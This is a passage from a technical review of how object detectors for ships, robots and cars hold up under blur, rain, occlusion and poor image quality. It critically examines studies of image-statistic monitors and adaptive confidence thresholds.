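Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of blur and brightness on ship detection in *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*. They used the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C and added ten more, including raindrops on the lens and a square that hides part of an object. They applied these to images from SeaShips, the Singapore Maritime Dataset and SSAVE, which shows Belgian waterways. The table shows the share of clean mAP that the largest YOLOv8 model kept at an IoU threshold of 0.5, averaged over five severities.

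| Corruption | SeaShips | Singapore | SSAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square over part of an object | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Raindrops on the lens | 99% | 92% | 97% |
| Defocus blur | 99% | 96% | 95% |
| Motion blur | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| Zoom blur | 66% | 52% | 40% |
| Brightness | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Low contrast | 70% | 77% | 67% |
| Low contrast and raindrops | 52% | 39% | 56% |

The squares lowered scores less than the patches in Bremerhaven did, but they also hid less. At the lowest severity, the square sat beside the object without touching it, and at the highest it covered half of the object's box. If the squares hid about a fifth of the object on average, a detector would keep about 80% of its clean score according to the straight line from the Bremerhaven test. All the detectors that Wang and colleagues tested on SeaShips kept between 80% and 89%. Losses were smaller on the other two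 collections, possibly because some frames contained several objects and the square hid only one. On the Singapore images, the detector also had only one class to choose from, so it couldn't mistake a half-hidden tanker for a cargo ship.

Defocus blur barely affected the ship detectors, although it cut YOLO-World's score on COCO-C by more than half. The ship detectors had been trained on the same kinds of scene they were tested on, and the Singapore training images included some real blur. SeaShips photographs are also 1,080 pixels high, so resizing them may have removed some of the blur.

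Raindrops and low contrast did much more harm together than either did alone. On SeaShips, the model kept 99% of its score with raindrops and 70% with low contrast. If the two effects multiplied, it would have kept 69% with both, but it kept only 52%. Testing one fault at a time could therefore overestimate how safe a camera will be on a wet, overcast day.

### A hidden object and a confident detector

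In the ship experiment, confidence fell as more of each ship disappeared, but it does not always fall when another object blocks the view. Yuanzhi He (2026), in *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation*, studied robots that have to pick a named object out of a cluttered group. Some of these robots act on the current image when a detector's confidence is high and move the camera for a better view when it is low.

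To test this rule, He needed a measure of visibility that didn't depend on a detector. A simulator can provide one because it records which object produced each pixel. The target counted as visible if it filled at least 40 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, a threshold of less than 0.1% of the frame.

The targets in the first experiment were a soup can, a milk carton and a can of tomato sauce. Each had 3, 6, 9 or 12 other food items arranged in an arc between it and the camera. The target was visible in every scene with three items and in 12% of scenes with twelve. The mean confidence of Grounding DINO, the text-prompted detector from the COCO-C tests, was 0.40 in both cases.

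A second experiment used 720 scenes and nine kinds of food, with the other items scattered at random in front of the target.

| Items in front of the target | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a visible target | 52% | 31% | 19% | 16% |
| Grounding DINO's mean confidence | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Scenes with confidence above 0.35 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

The rise in confidence from 0.48 to 0.51 is too small to mean much, but confidence would have had to fall clearly to be useful as an alarm. It depended more on what the object looked like than on whether it was visible. Cream cheese was never visible from the fixed camera and scored about 0.60, while ketchup was visible in 88% of its scenes and scored about 0.39.

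Scores stayed high because Grounding DINO drew its box around similar items nearby. This was correct in one sense, since its task was to find a category and something of that category was in view, but a robot sent to fetch a particular can would still reach for the wrong one. Even in the clearest scenes, where nothing hid the target, only 29% of Grounding DINO's confident boxes fitted the right object, because many enclosed the whole group.

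Two other models did better in the clear scenes. OWLv2, another text-prompted detector, and SAM 3, a segmentation model, put all their confident detections on the target when three items stood in front of it, but none when there were twelve. OWLv2's confidence fell as the target disappeared. Given one visible and one hidden target, it scored the visible one higher 76% of the time, compared with 50% for Grounding DINO, which is chance. A confidence threshold was still hard to set, because one that let through 95% of the scenes with a visible target also let through 95% of the scenes with twelve items in the way, and the target was hidden in most of those.

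Confidence could also fall when the target was clearly visible. In He's ring arrangements, the target stayed in plain view in almost every scene, but the share of scenes in which Grounding DINO's score passed the threshold dropped from 100% to about 40% as the ring filled up. A robot that moved its camera whenever the score was too low would have done so even when it already had a good view.

### The second simulator and real video

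The first simulator's lighting or food models could have caused these results, so He repeated the test in ManiSkill 3, which has a different renderer and different objects. Its 300 scenes showed household objects in random heaps, where they blocked one another from view without a wall placed to hide them. Grounding DINO's mean confidence was 0.44 in the quarter of scenes where the target was least visible and 0.47 in the quarter where it was most visible. The detection rate differed far more, with a box on the target in 3% of the least visible quarter and 36% of the most visible.

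Results on real video were more mixed. In 40 clips from the DAVIS collection, mean confidence fell from 0.73 when the object was fully visible to 0.53 when its visible area was less than 30% of its usual size in the clip. Grounding DINO returned a box for the object in 99% of the 138 frames below that 30% threshold, and 94% of those boxes missed it.

He attributes these misses to other objects of the same category, but that can explain only some of them. Only 39 of the 138 frames came from clips with a second such object, and in the other 99 the box was still on target only 8% of the time. The scoring rule may be partly responsible. If a tree hides two thirds of a dog and the detector correctly draws its box around the whole animal, the box has an IoU of about 0.33 with the visible part and counts as a miss. The simulator results are stronger evidence that confidence can be unaffected by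 occlusion.

### Why a missed object raises no alarm

Detectors can "fail silently", as Becker and colleagues put it. If a detector misses a pedestrian, it draws no box there, so there is no low score to trigger an alarm. Suppose a pedestrian is half hidden behind a parked car, and the detector finds only the car, with a score of 0.95. The output would be the same if the pedestrian were not there.

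Averaging the scores over the whole image doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 finds four ships with scores of 0.95, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.52, an average of 0.65. Grime on the lens then lowers every score by 0.10. Three ships fall below the threshold and disappear from the output, so the average rises to 0.85, the score of the one ship left.

A monitor could also check the boxes below the threshold, where it might find the three missed ships with scores of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.42. This can help when an object is partly visible, but detectors also produce many weak boxes on waves, shadows and other background, and a completely hidden object may produce no box.

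Earlier frames can show that something has disappeared. One version of this check compared the detector's box with the place where the target was last visible. For OWLv2, this separated hidden targets from visible ones 72% of the time if the remembered position was exact, but only 53% of the time if it was off by about ten pixels. The items hiding the target were so close to it in the image that a box on one of them looked like a box on the target. The method might work better on a road, where a lorry that hides a pedestrian belongs to a different class.

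Adding viewpoints helped much more. In 40 scenes with a hidden soup can, the robot could locate the can in 5% from the fixed camera and in all of them after combining three better views. The estimated position was within 10 cm of the true one in 58% of the scenes, which is rough for a gripper. Choosing those views meant searching up to 24 candidates in the main experiment, and He did not measure how long the camera movements would take. A moving car gets new views as it drives, though they may come too late for it to brake. A harbour with one fixed camera would need a second elsewhere on the quay.

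## Whether brightness, entropy and sharpness predict missed objects

A detector's output may contain no sign of an object it missed, so a monitor meant to warn of misses has to examine the image. The method that takes the least computation is to measure brightness, contrast, entropy or sharpness and raise an alarm when a value is unusual. This works only if unusual values correlate with missed objects, and the evidence for that is mixed.

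### Rain on the road

Rain changes many properties of a road image at once. In *Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications*, Brophy, Mullins and colleagues (2025) tested whether detection changes with these properties. They ran seven detectors trained on COCO photographs on about 30,000 daytime dashcam images from BDD100K, a large public driving dataset. Of these images, 2,903 were labeled "rainy".

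Detection hardly changed in rain. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 0.39 on dry images to 0.38 on rainy ones, while that of the medium-sized YOLOv8 rose from 0.311 to 0.313. When precision was averaged over stricter thresholds as well, the largest YOLOv8 improved slightly on medium-sized objects, from 0.264 to 0.272. Scores fell more on large objects, with RTMDet's dropping from 0.512 to 0.448. In rain, all the detectors made fewer mistakes about an object's class, but most of them placed their boxes less accurately.

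The image statistics changed much more clearly:

| Statistic in rain | Objects | Background around them |
|---|---|---|
| Mean grey value | 5% higher | No significant change |
| Variance of grey values | 12% lower | 14% lower |
| Entropy | No significant change | Significantly lower |
| Colour saturation | 20% lower | 26% lower |

A monitor that treated these changes as damage would have flagged many images on which the detectors worked about as well as usual.

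Brophy and colleagues measured the statistics inside hand-drawn outlines of the objects and in the area just around them, not over the full frame. Only 2,115 of the images had such outlines, and 210 of those were rainy, so the statistics cover far fewer images than the detection scores do.

The researchers suggest that objects stand out better when rain removes detail from the background. The drop in background entropy fits this idea, but the slight drop in contrast between objects and background doesn't. They call their explanations speculative.

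A statistically significant change can also be useless for sorting individual images. Suppose objects have a mean grey value of 100 in dry images and 105 in rainy ones, with a standard deviation of 40 in both. With 20,000 objects from dry images and 2,000 from rainy ones, the difference is more than five standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. Yet if one object were picked at random from each group, the one from the rainy images would be brighter only 54% of the time.

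The study doesn't show that heavy rain is harmless. The "rainy" label covers drizzle, downpours, drops on the windscreen and roads still wet after rain, so a few very bad images could have little effect on the average. The dry and rainy images also show different scenes.

### Inside the box and over the full frame

The bluebird benchmark from the first section directly compares full-frame statistics with the same statistics for the object. Arriaga Santana and colleagues labelled 529 birds in 505 extra frames from four new recordings. They grouped the birds by the brightness and contrast of the full frame, and separately by the brightness and contrast inside each bird's ground-truth box, then calculated each model's recall for every group.

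The table gives the group with the lowest recall. Mask R-CNN, like SAM 3, is a segmentation network.

| Model | Brightness, frame | Brightness, box | Contrast, frame | Contrast, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | Dark, 84% | Dark, 78% | Medium, 85% | Low, 86% |
| YOLO-World, trained on the birds | Neutral, 86% | Dark, 78% | Medium, 86% | Low, 87% |
| Mask R-CNN | Neutral, 94% | Bright, 96% | Low, 94% | Low, 94% |
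| SAM 3 | Neutral, 84% | Dark, 86% | Low, 87% | Low, 81% |
| YOLO-World, untrained | Bright, 23% | Dark, 19% | High, 22% | Low, 18% |

When contrast was measured inside the box, all five models did worst on the low-contrast group. When it was measured over the full frame, two models did worst on low contrast, two on medium and one on high. Brightness inside the box also mattered more for the two trained detectors, which both found 98% of the birds in their best group and 78% of the darkest ones.

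The full-frame values are poor guides partly because the birds are so small and partly because they include background detail. Arriaga Santana and colleagues measured clutter as the share of edge pixels outside the birds' boxes. RT-DETR found 77% of the birds in the most cluttered frames, 23 points fewer than in its best group, and no other factor affected it as much. Sharp leaves and twigs behind a bird therefore make it harder to find, but they also raise the frame's Laplacian variance, so a high sharpness score can come from a bird in focus, a detailed background, or both.

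Even when measured inside the bounding box, sharpness was an imperfect predictor of missed birds. Three models did worst on the blurriest birds, but RT-DETR and the trained YOLO-World did worst on birds of medium sharpness.

These results are based on few missed birds, only 51 for RT-DETR. A "dark" group may also consist largely of frames from one recording, with its own viewpoint and background. When the researchers analysed all the factors together and allowed for differences between recordings, higher brightness and higher contrast were associated with lower recall in every model, the opposite of the pattern in most of the in-box groups. The factors overlap, so neither result shows what caused the misses.

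*DAC-SDC Low Power Object Detection Challenge for UAV Applications* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports a more encouraging result from an older competition to find objects in drone images using small, low-power computers. Among the entries that ran on graphics processors, accuracy rose almost linearly with the brightness of the full image. The dataset held 150,000 images, each with one target that typically filled 1% to 2% of the frame.

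Accuracy also tended to rise with the object's average local entropy, which the organisers called the amount of information. They calculated entropy in patches of 5 by 5 pixels and averaged it over the object, so this measure also described the object rather than the whole frame. The entries did well on drones and paragliders despite having few training images of either, which the organisers attribute to plain backgrounds, such as sky, and the objects' distinctive shapes. A frame that is mostly plain sky has low entropy, so a check for low entropy across the full frame could have flagged some of the easiest images in the contest.

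The brightness result may have a similar explanation. The organisers did not separate brightness from the type of object, and an image with a lot of sky is usually both bright and uncluttered.

### A small car and a stop sign

Ronan, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty for Mobile Robot Object Detection*, found a link in a much simpler setting. They drove a model car along a two-metre track towards a stop sign while varying the lighting, the car's speed and the background props. For each image they recorded brightness, contrast, total edge length and the car's speed. They then trained models to predict how far the detector's confidence would fall below its usual level in good conditions at the same distance from the sign.

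The best model, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), had a typical error of 0.045. Always guessing the average loss gave an error of 0.054, so the model explained about 31% of the variation. Brightness and edge length contributed most to its predictions, and speed contributed least.

The model predicted how much confidence the detector lost, not whether it missed a sign. The published errors imply an average loss of about 0.06, which would push a detection below the threshold only if its confidence was already close to it.

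Two decisions may also have made the task look easier than it is. Ronan and colleagues removed the distances at which confidence varied most erratically, probably because of glare, although a monitor would be especially useful there. They also say they drew each sample of the data with replacement and then split it into training and test sets. If they did so in that order, about 55% of the test entries had an exact copy in the training set.

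A model trained on one sign in one room can also learn what a normal image looks like there. On a road, the background changes constantly, and a clear view of a wall can have the same edge length as a blurred view of a forest.

### Nine scores for photographs of circuit boards

Repair technicians photograph damaged circuit boards with their phones, often from too far away or out of focus. In *Investigating the Impact of Image Quality Acquisition to Deep Object Detection Performance*, Cabral, Santiago and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine quality scores could identify the photographs on which a damage detector would perform poorly. They trained detectors on 3,402 real photographs and tested them on 699 others. For each score, they tried many cut-offs and kept the one that gave the largest gap in mAP between accepted and rejected photographs.

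These are some of the results for YOLOv6:

| Score | Photographs rejected | Gap in mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the picture that the board fills | 1% | 0.21 |
| Noise | 1% | 0.17 |
| Laplacian variance | 25% | 0.13 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio of the background | 1% | 0.11 |
| Glare | 2% | 0.00 |

Together, the useful scores rejected 30% of the photographs. mAP was 0.15 higher and recall 0.14 higher on the accepted photographs than on the rejected ones. The gaps were similar for a second detector, Mask R-CNN.

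The gain from filtering is smaller than the 0.15 difference between the two groups. If 30% of the photographs score 0.15 lower than the rest, removing them raises the average by only 0.045. The damage in the rejected photographs also stays undetected until someone takes a better picture, which a technician can do in seconds but a moving car can't.

Cabral and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same photographs that they used to measure the gaps, which makes the gaps look larger than they would on new photographs. This matters most where a cut-off rejected only seven photographs, or 1%. If the detector's score varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.3, seven photographs picked at random would average at least 0.11 below the overall mean about one time in six, even without a search for the best cut-off. The gap for Laplacian variance is much harder to attribute to chance,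 because it is based on 175 rejected photographs and is about five standard errors.

However, it's unclear whether the Laplacian cut-off of 253 rejected blurred photographs or sharp ones. The researchers describe the 175 rejected photographs as blurred, but they also list lower scores as better, even though a high Laplacian variance means a sharp image. All seven photographs rejected for noise were among the 175. Noise of 4 grey levels, the cut-off for the noise score, would normally add 320 to the Laplacian variance, enough to put a photograph above 253. The rejected quarter may therefore be the noisiest and most detailed photographs instead of the blurred ones.

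The glare score failed because it measured how much of the picture was washed out, and the highest values came from white tables and labels, which didn't affect detection. The reflections that caused errors were small, mould-like spots on metal parts. Measuring glare only on the board didn't help either, because errors depended on the position and shape of reflections, not their total area.

### A learned quality score

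*Data Quality Matters* (Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues, 2025) compared ten image measures with the change in a detector's output when 2,126 driving images were compressed or replaced with computer-rendered copies. LPIPS, the neural-network comparison used earlier to match blur levels, followed the change best, but it needs the undamaged original, which a car doesn't have. Entropy varied so much that it couldn't even separate compressed images from rendered ones.

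In *Assessing the Impact of Image Quality on Object-Detection Algorithms*, Venkataramanan, Facktor and colleagues (2022) trained a score that uses only the image. Their dataset, LIVE-RoadImpairs, contains 789 frames from phone videos of roads. The impairments are real rain, snow, darkness, blur and glare, as well as plant oil put on the lens to imitate fingerprints.

They first scored the YOLOv3 detector on 222 labelled images. Each object's score combined the IoU of its box with the probability the detector gave the correct class. They then divided each image into small patches and measured the strength of stripes at several widths and angles. They gave more weight to areas where objects usually appear, so glare in the sky counted for less than glare on the road. They trained a regression model to predict YOLOv3's score from these measurements.

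The table compares the average score in the 50 test images with the average prediction for all the images of each kind.

| Condition | YOLOv3's score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| No visible impairment | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Oil on the lens | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Light rain | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Night | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Out of focus | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Heavy rain | 0.06 | 0.56 |

The model predicted average scores well for darkness and poor focus but failed badly on heavy rain, although only three test images showed it. Its predictions for single images, which a monitor needs, were weak, with a mean error of 0.26. Always guessing 0.5 would give a mean error of 0.25 if the true scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

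The score also gives little weight to the objects that are easiest to miss, because each object counts in proportion to its area. In an image with a car of 300 by 200 pixels and a distant bicycle of 20 by 50, missing the bicycle completely would lower the score by less than 0.02. The labels covered vehicles, stop signs and fire hydrants, but not pedestrians.

### Spots, plain skies and night

Even a serious fault can leave a full-frame statistic almost unchanged. For example, a lump of mud that hides 60 by 60 pixels of a 1,920 by 1,080 image takes up 0.17% of the frame, but it is large enough to cover a pedestrian 60 m away, who is about 34 pixels tall in the earlier example. If the frame has a mean grey value of 110 and the mud has a value of 20, the mean falls by 0.16 and the entropy typically changes by about 0.01 bits or less, which are smaller changes than a passing cloud would cause.

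Dividing the frame into tiles makes the spot easier to find, since the spot would cover most of a 64-by-64-pixel tile if the two lined up. But a tile full of plain sky or smooth road also has low contrast and low entropy, so the monitor needs information about what that part of the scene should look like.

Low entropy often means only that the scene is simple. The *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes using low entropy to remove pictures with flat backgrounds from an image editor's training data. On a ship, the same rule would reject clear views of the sea and sky.

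Noise can raise an image's entropy, so high entropy doesn't prove that the image is good. *A Dual-Branch Collaborative Framework for Joint Optimization of Underwater Image Enhancement* (2026) makes this point about underwater photographs and reports no simple link between quality scores and detection. Histogram equalisation, which spreads an image's grey values over a wider range, lowered a detector's mAP from 0.794 to 0.769.

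Brightness falls at night even when nothing is wrong with the camera. Detection does get worse in the dark, as YOLOv3's score of 0.45 shows, so a low-brightness alarm at night may correctly signal poorer detection even when the lens is fine. If the alarm told drivers to clean the camera every evening, it would soon stop being useful.

As the light fades, a camera's automatic exposure keeps average brightness near a target, so brightness can stay normal while motion blur and noise increase. Brophy and colleagues left out night images because the camera can no longer maintain that target in low light.

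Comparing each frame with recent frames from the same camera avoids some of these problems. The surveillance monitor by Ma and colleagues does this and uses the camera's own day–night signal to suppress alarms when the camera changes mode. It reports a covered lens only when the texture falls below 45% of its recent level and the mean brightness shifts by more than 20 grey levels. The brightness condition prevents some false alarms, but it can also make the monitor miss a lens that drifts out of focus, because blur leaves the mean brightness unchanged.

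A moving camera has no stable reference, because texture can fall sharply when a car leaves a town for open country, even if the camera has no fault. A fixed threshold on Laplacian variance, such as the one the walking robot in *LOVON* (2025) uses to discard blurred frames, is exposed to the same kind of change.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate alarm can be wrong most of the time if faults are rare. Suppose 1% of frames are degraded, and an alarm catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the good frames. Suppose too that the detector misses an object in 40% of degraded frames and 10% of good ones, and that within each group the alarm is no more likely to flag a frame with a miss. In 10,000 frames, the expected numbers would be:

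| | Degraded | Good | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged frames | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Frames with a missed object | 40 | 990 | 1,030 |
| Flagged frames with a missed object | 36 | 49.5 | 85.5 |

Of the 585 alarms, 90, or about 15%, come from degraded frames. If 10% of frames were degraded, as might happen on a muddy building site, the share would rise to 67%. If only one frame in a thousand were degraded, it would fall below 2%. An alarm that works well in a test with many degraded frames can therefore work poorly in ordinary driving.

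The alarm is even worse at finding missed objects. It flags only 8% of the frames that contain one, because most misses happen in good frames, where the missed objects are small, hidden or unusual. About 15% of the flagged frames contain a miss, compared with 10% of all frames. These figures depend on the assumed miss rates, but the problem remains whenever good frames are common enough to account for most misses.

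If 1% of frames are degraded, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be real. At 30 frames per second, a 5% rate produces about one and a half false alarms every second, too many for any system to stop the car or alert the driver each time.

False alarms usually come in runs, because a plain sky or a dark tunnel can trigger the alarm for hundreds of frames in succession. Waiting for three flagged frames in a row therefore won't usually cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 8,000, as it would if the errors were independent. A system can also respond more mildly, for example by making the detector more cautious when a combination of a dozen statistics looks poor, so that each false alarm does less harm.

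## A monitor that makes the detector more cautious on poor images

A monitor can respond to a poor image by lowering the detector's confidence threshold for a few frames, so the software also keeps lower-confidence boxes that may contain pedestrians. In *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) describe such a system from the German Aerospace Center. They call it "fail-degraded", meaning it keeps working at reduced performance when something goes wrong. A fail-operational system would keep its full performance, for example by switching from the camera to a laser scanner.

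The researchers argue that missing a pedestrian is usually worse than braking when no one is there. A needless stop may cause a rear-end collision, but the bodywork protects the people inside the cars. Another sensor can also check a box that the detector has drawn, but there is no box to check when the detector misses a pedestrian.

### Twelve statistics and one likelihood

The system computes twelve statistics for every image:

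| Statistic | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Brightness | Mean grey value |
| Contrast | Standard deviation of the grey values |
| Skewness | How lopsided the pixel values are |
| Overexposure | Share of very bright pixels |
| Underexposure | Share of very dark pixels |
| Colourfulness | How vivid the colours look |
| Saturation | Mean colour saturation |
| Sharpness | Response to the Laplacian |
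| Energy | Total strength of the striped patterns that make up the image |
| Spectral centre | Where that strength is centred, from coarse to fine |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Signal relative to noise |
| PSNR | Logarithm of the mean image value |

PSNR normally compares an image with its undamaged original, but this version uses only the image itself. Entropy is not on the list.

Kees and colleagues count an image as good if its twelve values resemble those of the detector's training images, because neural networks tend to do worse on unfamiliar input. They measure the resemblance with a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one and can run in reverse. This flow takes in twelve numbers and returns twelve others. Training adjusts it until the outputs for the training images look like independent draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a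 standard deviation of 1. For a new image, the flow gives a log-likelihood:

L = log |det J| − ½‖z‖² − (12/2) log 2π

Here z stands for the twelve outputs. The middle term lowers L as z moves away from zero, and the last term is a constant. J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs, and |det J| is the factor by which the flow stretches the space around the image. A large stretch means the training images were tightly packed there, so it raises L.

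The stretch factor would normally be slow to calculate, so the team used a design from *Density estimation using Real NVP* (Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio, 2016) that makes it easy. Each layer splits the numbers into two groups and leaves one group unchanged. It scales and shifts the other group by amounts that small networks compute from the unchanged numbers. The next layer swaps the groups. The stretch factor is then the product of the scale factors.

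A joint model can flag combinations that separate limits would miss. Suppose contrast and sharpness follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average on contrast and 1.5 below on sharpness has a log-likelihood 21 lower than a fairly ordinary image that is 1.5 above on both, although neither value is unusual by itself. A blurred picture of a high-contrast scene could have this combination.

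L is the logarithm of a density, not of a probability, so it can be well above zero. Its scale also depends on how the team normalised the statistics. Halving all twelve values would raise L by 12 × ln 2, or 8.3, even with the same images, so a cut-off chosen for one flow does not apply to another.

Using statistics instead of pixels avoids a known bias towards simple images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow on small photographs of animals and vehicles. It gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. Single-colour images got the highest likelihoods of all, and moving every pixel towards mid-grey raised an image's likelihood. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images always get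 the highest likelihoods, and *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirmed the bias in a newer type of model. Blur makes an image simpler, so a flow trained on pixels could well rate a blurred road as more normal than a sharp one.

### From likelihood to threshold

The system turns L into a confidence threshold with this rule:

conf = 0.5 tanh(α(L − τ)) + 0.5

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the threshold lies between 0 and 1. The threshold equals 0.5 when L = τ, and α sets how quickly it changes. Kees and colleagues chose τ = 33, roughly the median L of the training images, and α = 0.15. They also capped the threshold at 0.7.

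| L | Threshold from the formula | Threshold used |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the first section's example, a detector drew six boxes on images with five pedestrians. If those images had an L of 36, the system would keep four boxes and find three pedestrians, with one wrong box. With an L of 30, it would keep all six boxes and find four pedestrians, with two wrong boxes. The detector drew no box for the fifth pedestrian, so the system would miss that pedestrian at any threshold.

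Because τ is close to the median, about half of the training images would get a threshold of 0.5 or lower. The cap takes effect only when L exceeds about 35.8. The system is therefore more cautious than one with a fixed threshold of 0.7, on most ordinary images as well as on faulty ones.

### Six simulated faults

The team trained the flow on BDD100K, the driving dataset from the rain study, and checked whether L falls when an image is damaged. They took five random images and added six faults at ten strengths each:

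- darkness
- noise
- Gaussian blur
- dirt on the lens, drawn as semi-transparent circles
- lens flare
- a rolling-shutter fault that shifts each row of pixels sideways

L fell for all six faults, though at very different rates. Five images are enough to show that the flow responds to these faults, but too few to estimate how often it would miss one or raise a false alarm on the road.

A low L can also mean that an image is merely unfamiliar. The researchers compared 100 images from each of three sources. Test images from BDD100K had high L values, and photographs from European roads had a wider spread. Values for images from the driving simulator CARLA hardly overlapped with those for BDD100K. The rule would therefore lower the threshold for rendered images even when their quality is not poor. Conversely, if the training set contains many dark images, the flow will give night images a high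 L, and the threshold will stay high even though detection is harder at night.

### More recall, by construction

For the detection test, Kees and colleagues trained a YOLOv11 detector and the transformer-based DETR to find pedestrians in BDD100K. They compared the adaptive threshold with a fixed threshold of 0.7. They calculated recall and precision for each frame and averaged the results.

| Detector | Threshold | Recall | Precision |
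|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | Fixed | 0.428 | 0.996 |
| YOLOv11 | Adaptive | 0.474 | 0.984 |
| DETR | Fixed | 0.605 | 0.366 |
| DETR | Adaptive | 0.627 | 0.349 |

With the fixed threshold, YOLOv11 tended to miss more pedestrians in images with a low L, but the boxes it drew were nearly always correct. The same pattern appeared in the moved-sensor experiment on ageing cameras. The adaptive threshold raised YOLOv11's recall in 377 images. It lowered precision in 25 and raised it in two. Precision can rise when the extra boxes are correct.

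Recall rose, but it could not have fallen, because the adaptive threshold never exceeds the fixed threshold of 0.7. The system therefore keeps every box that the fixed threshold keeps and sometimes adds more. The same would be true of a rule that picked a random threshold below 0.7 for each image.

A fairer test would compare the system with YOLOv11 at a lower fixed threshold, chosen so that its precision is also 0.984. The monitor is useful only if YOLOv11's recall at that threshold is below 0.474. Another test would shuffle the adaptive thresholds among the images, which keeps the mix of thresholds but removes any link with image quality. The paper reports neither comparison.

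The fixed threshold of 0.7 was also easy to beat. At that threshold, YOLOv11 produced almost no false boxes but missed more than half of the pedestrians, so the threshold could have been much lower for all images. The software that supplies YOLOv11 uses a default of 0.25.

### When a threshold should depend on the image

Whether an adaptive threshold can beat a fixed one depends on what the scores mean. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, use a simple cost rule. Suppose a missed object costs as much as λ false alarms, and a box has a probability p of being right. Keeping the box costs 1 − p on average, and dropping it costs λp. The system should therefore keep the box if

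p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the system should keep every box with at least a 20% chance of being right. Suppose boxes scored 0.3 are right 10% of the time in clear images and 30% of the time in blurred ones. The system should then drop these boxes in clear images and keep them in blurred ones, as Kees and colleagues intend. But if they are right equally often in both, one threshold is best for all images. If noise produces many false boxes with a score of 0.3, the threshold should be higher for noisy images.

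Kassem Sbeyti and Klein (2026), in *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection*, vary the threshold with distance from the camera because distant objects get lower scores even when their boxes are correct. They estimate the distance of each box and learn how the threshold should change with it. In their best case, this recovered 95 correct boxes for every false one. Their threshold can differ between two boxes in the same image, whereas the rule by Kees and colleagues treats every box in a frame the same way.

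The evidence for image-wide thresholds is weaker. Taylor and colleagues tested a YOLOv8x detector on BDD100K and on DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand. Giving each weather condition its own threshold changed the total cost by −2% to +3% compared with one threshold for all. They also tried to choose a threshold for each image from its pixels, the pattern of confidence scores and the detector's internal features. All these attempts failed tests with criteria they had fixed in advance. On BDD100K, choosing the best threshold for every image in hindsight would do better, but 87% to 91% of that advantage was due to chance.

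Taylor and colleagues did not test the flow with its twelve statistics, so it might succeed where their methods failed. But their results make it likely that a lower fixed threshold would have achieved much of the same gain in recall.

A single threshold can still break a safety requirement in particular conditions. Taylor and colleagues set a limit of 20% missed objects. One threshold for all the DAWN images missed 25% in fog, and a threshold set on clear BDD100K days missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate thresholds brought the misses back to the limit, with these costs:

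| Images | False boxes per image |
|---|---|
| DAWN, by weather | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| BDD100K at night | 43 to 117 |

A manufacturer may need only one threshold to minimise total cost, but it needs several if it has to meet a limit in every condition. The car must then recognise the current conditions to select the right threshold, and the researchers' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog.

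Lowering the threshold also doesn't recover every missed object. In the tests by Taylor and colleagues, 11% to 18% of objects had no matching box even at a confidence threshold of 0.001. Kees and colleagues acknowledge the opposite danger, that their system might always report a pedestrian on a completely corrupted image, so the car would never set off. On a motorway, the same false boxes could trigger emergency braking.

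The team's conference abstract, published by HIFIS (2025), a digital service for German research centres, proposed comparing the adaptive threshold with a detector trained to be cautious. The 2026 paper tests only the threshold and leaves this kind of training to future work.

### A monitor trained on damaged images

In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker and colleagues built a monitor that learns to recognize image degradation. They attached a small network to several layers of a ready-made detector, which they left unchanged. The network condenses the detector's internal features into a short list of numbers that gives the image's position in an abstract space.

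To train the small network, the researchers damage two photographs with the same random sequence of effects, such as blur followed by compression. Training moves the two images closer together in the space and pushes images with other kinds of damage away, so a blurred street should end up much closer to a blurred dog than to a noisy street. The network is also trained to separate each damaged image from an enlarged crop of its centre, which has lost more detail, so that it learns to respond to small differences in quality.

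The monitor scores an image by its distance from the average position of clean training images. Training it requires no examples of missed objects. The monitor added 0.67 milliseconds to the 4.87 that YOLOv10 needed for an image.

Becker and colleagues tested how well this score and several alternatives separate clean COCO images from damaged ones. The image effects used in training partly differed from the test corruptions, which came from the software behind COCO-C. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a random damaged image gets a worse score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%.

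| Monitor | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from clean images (YOLOv10) | 88.6% | 89.8% | 97.1% |
| Classifier trained on clean and damaged images | 85.4% | 86.4% | 90.2% |
| BRISQUE, a standard image-quality score | 74.7% | 79.1% | 82.5% |
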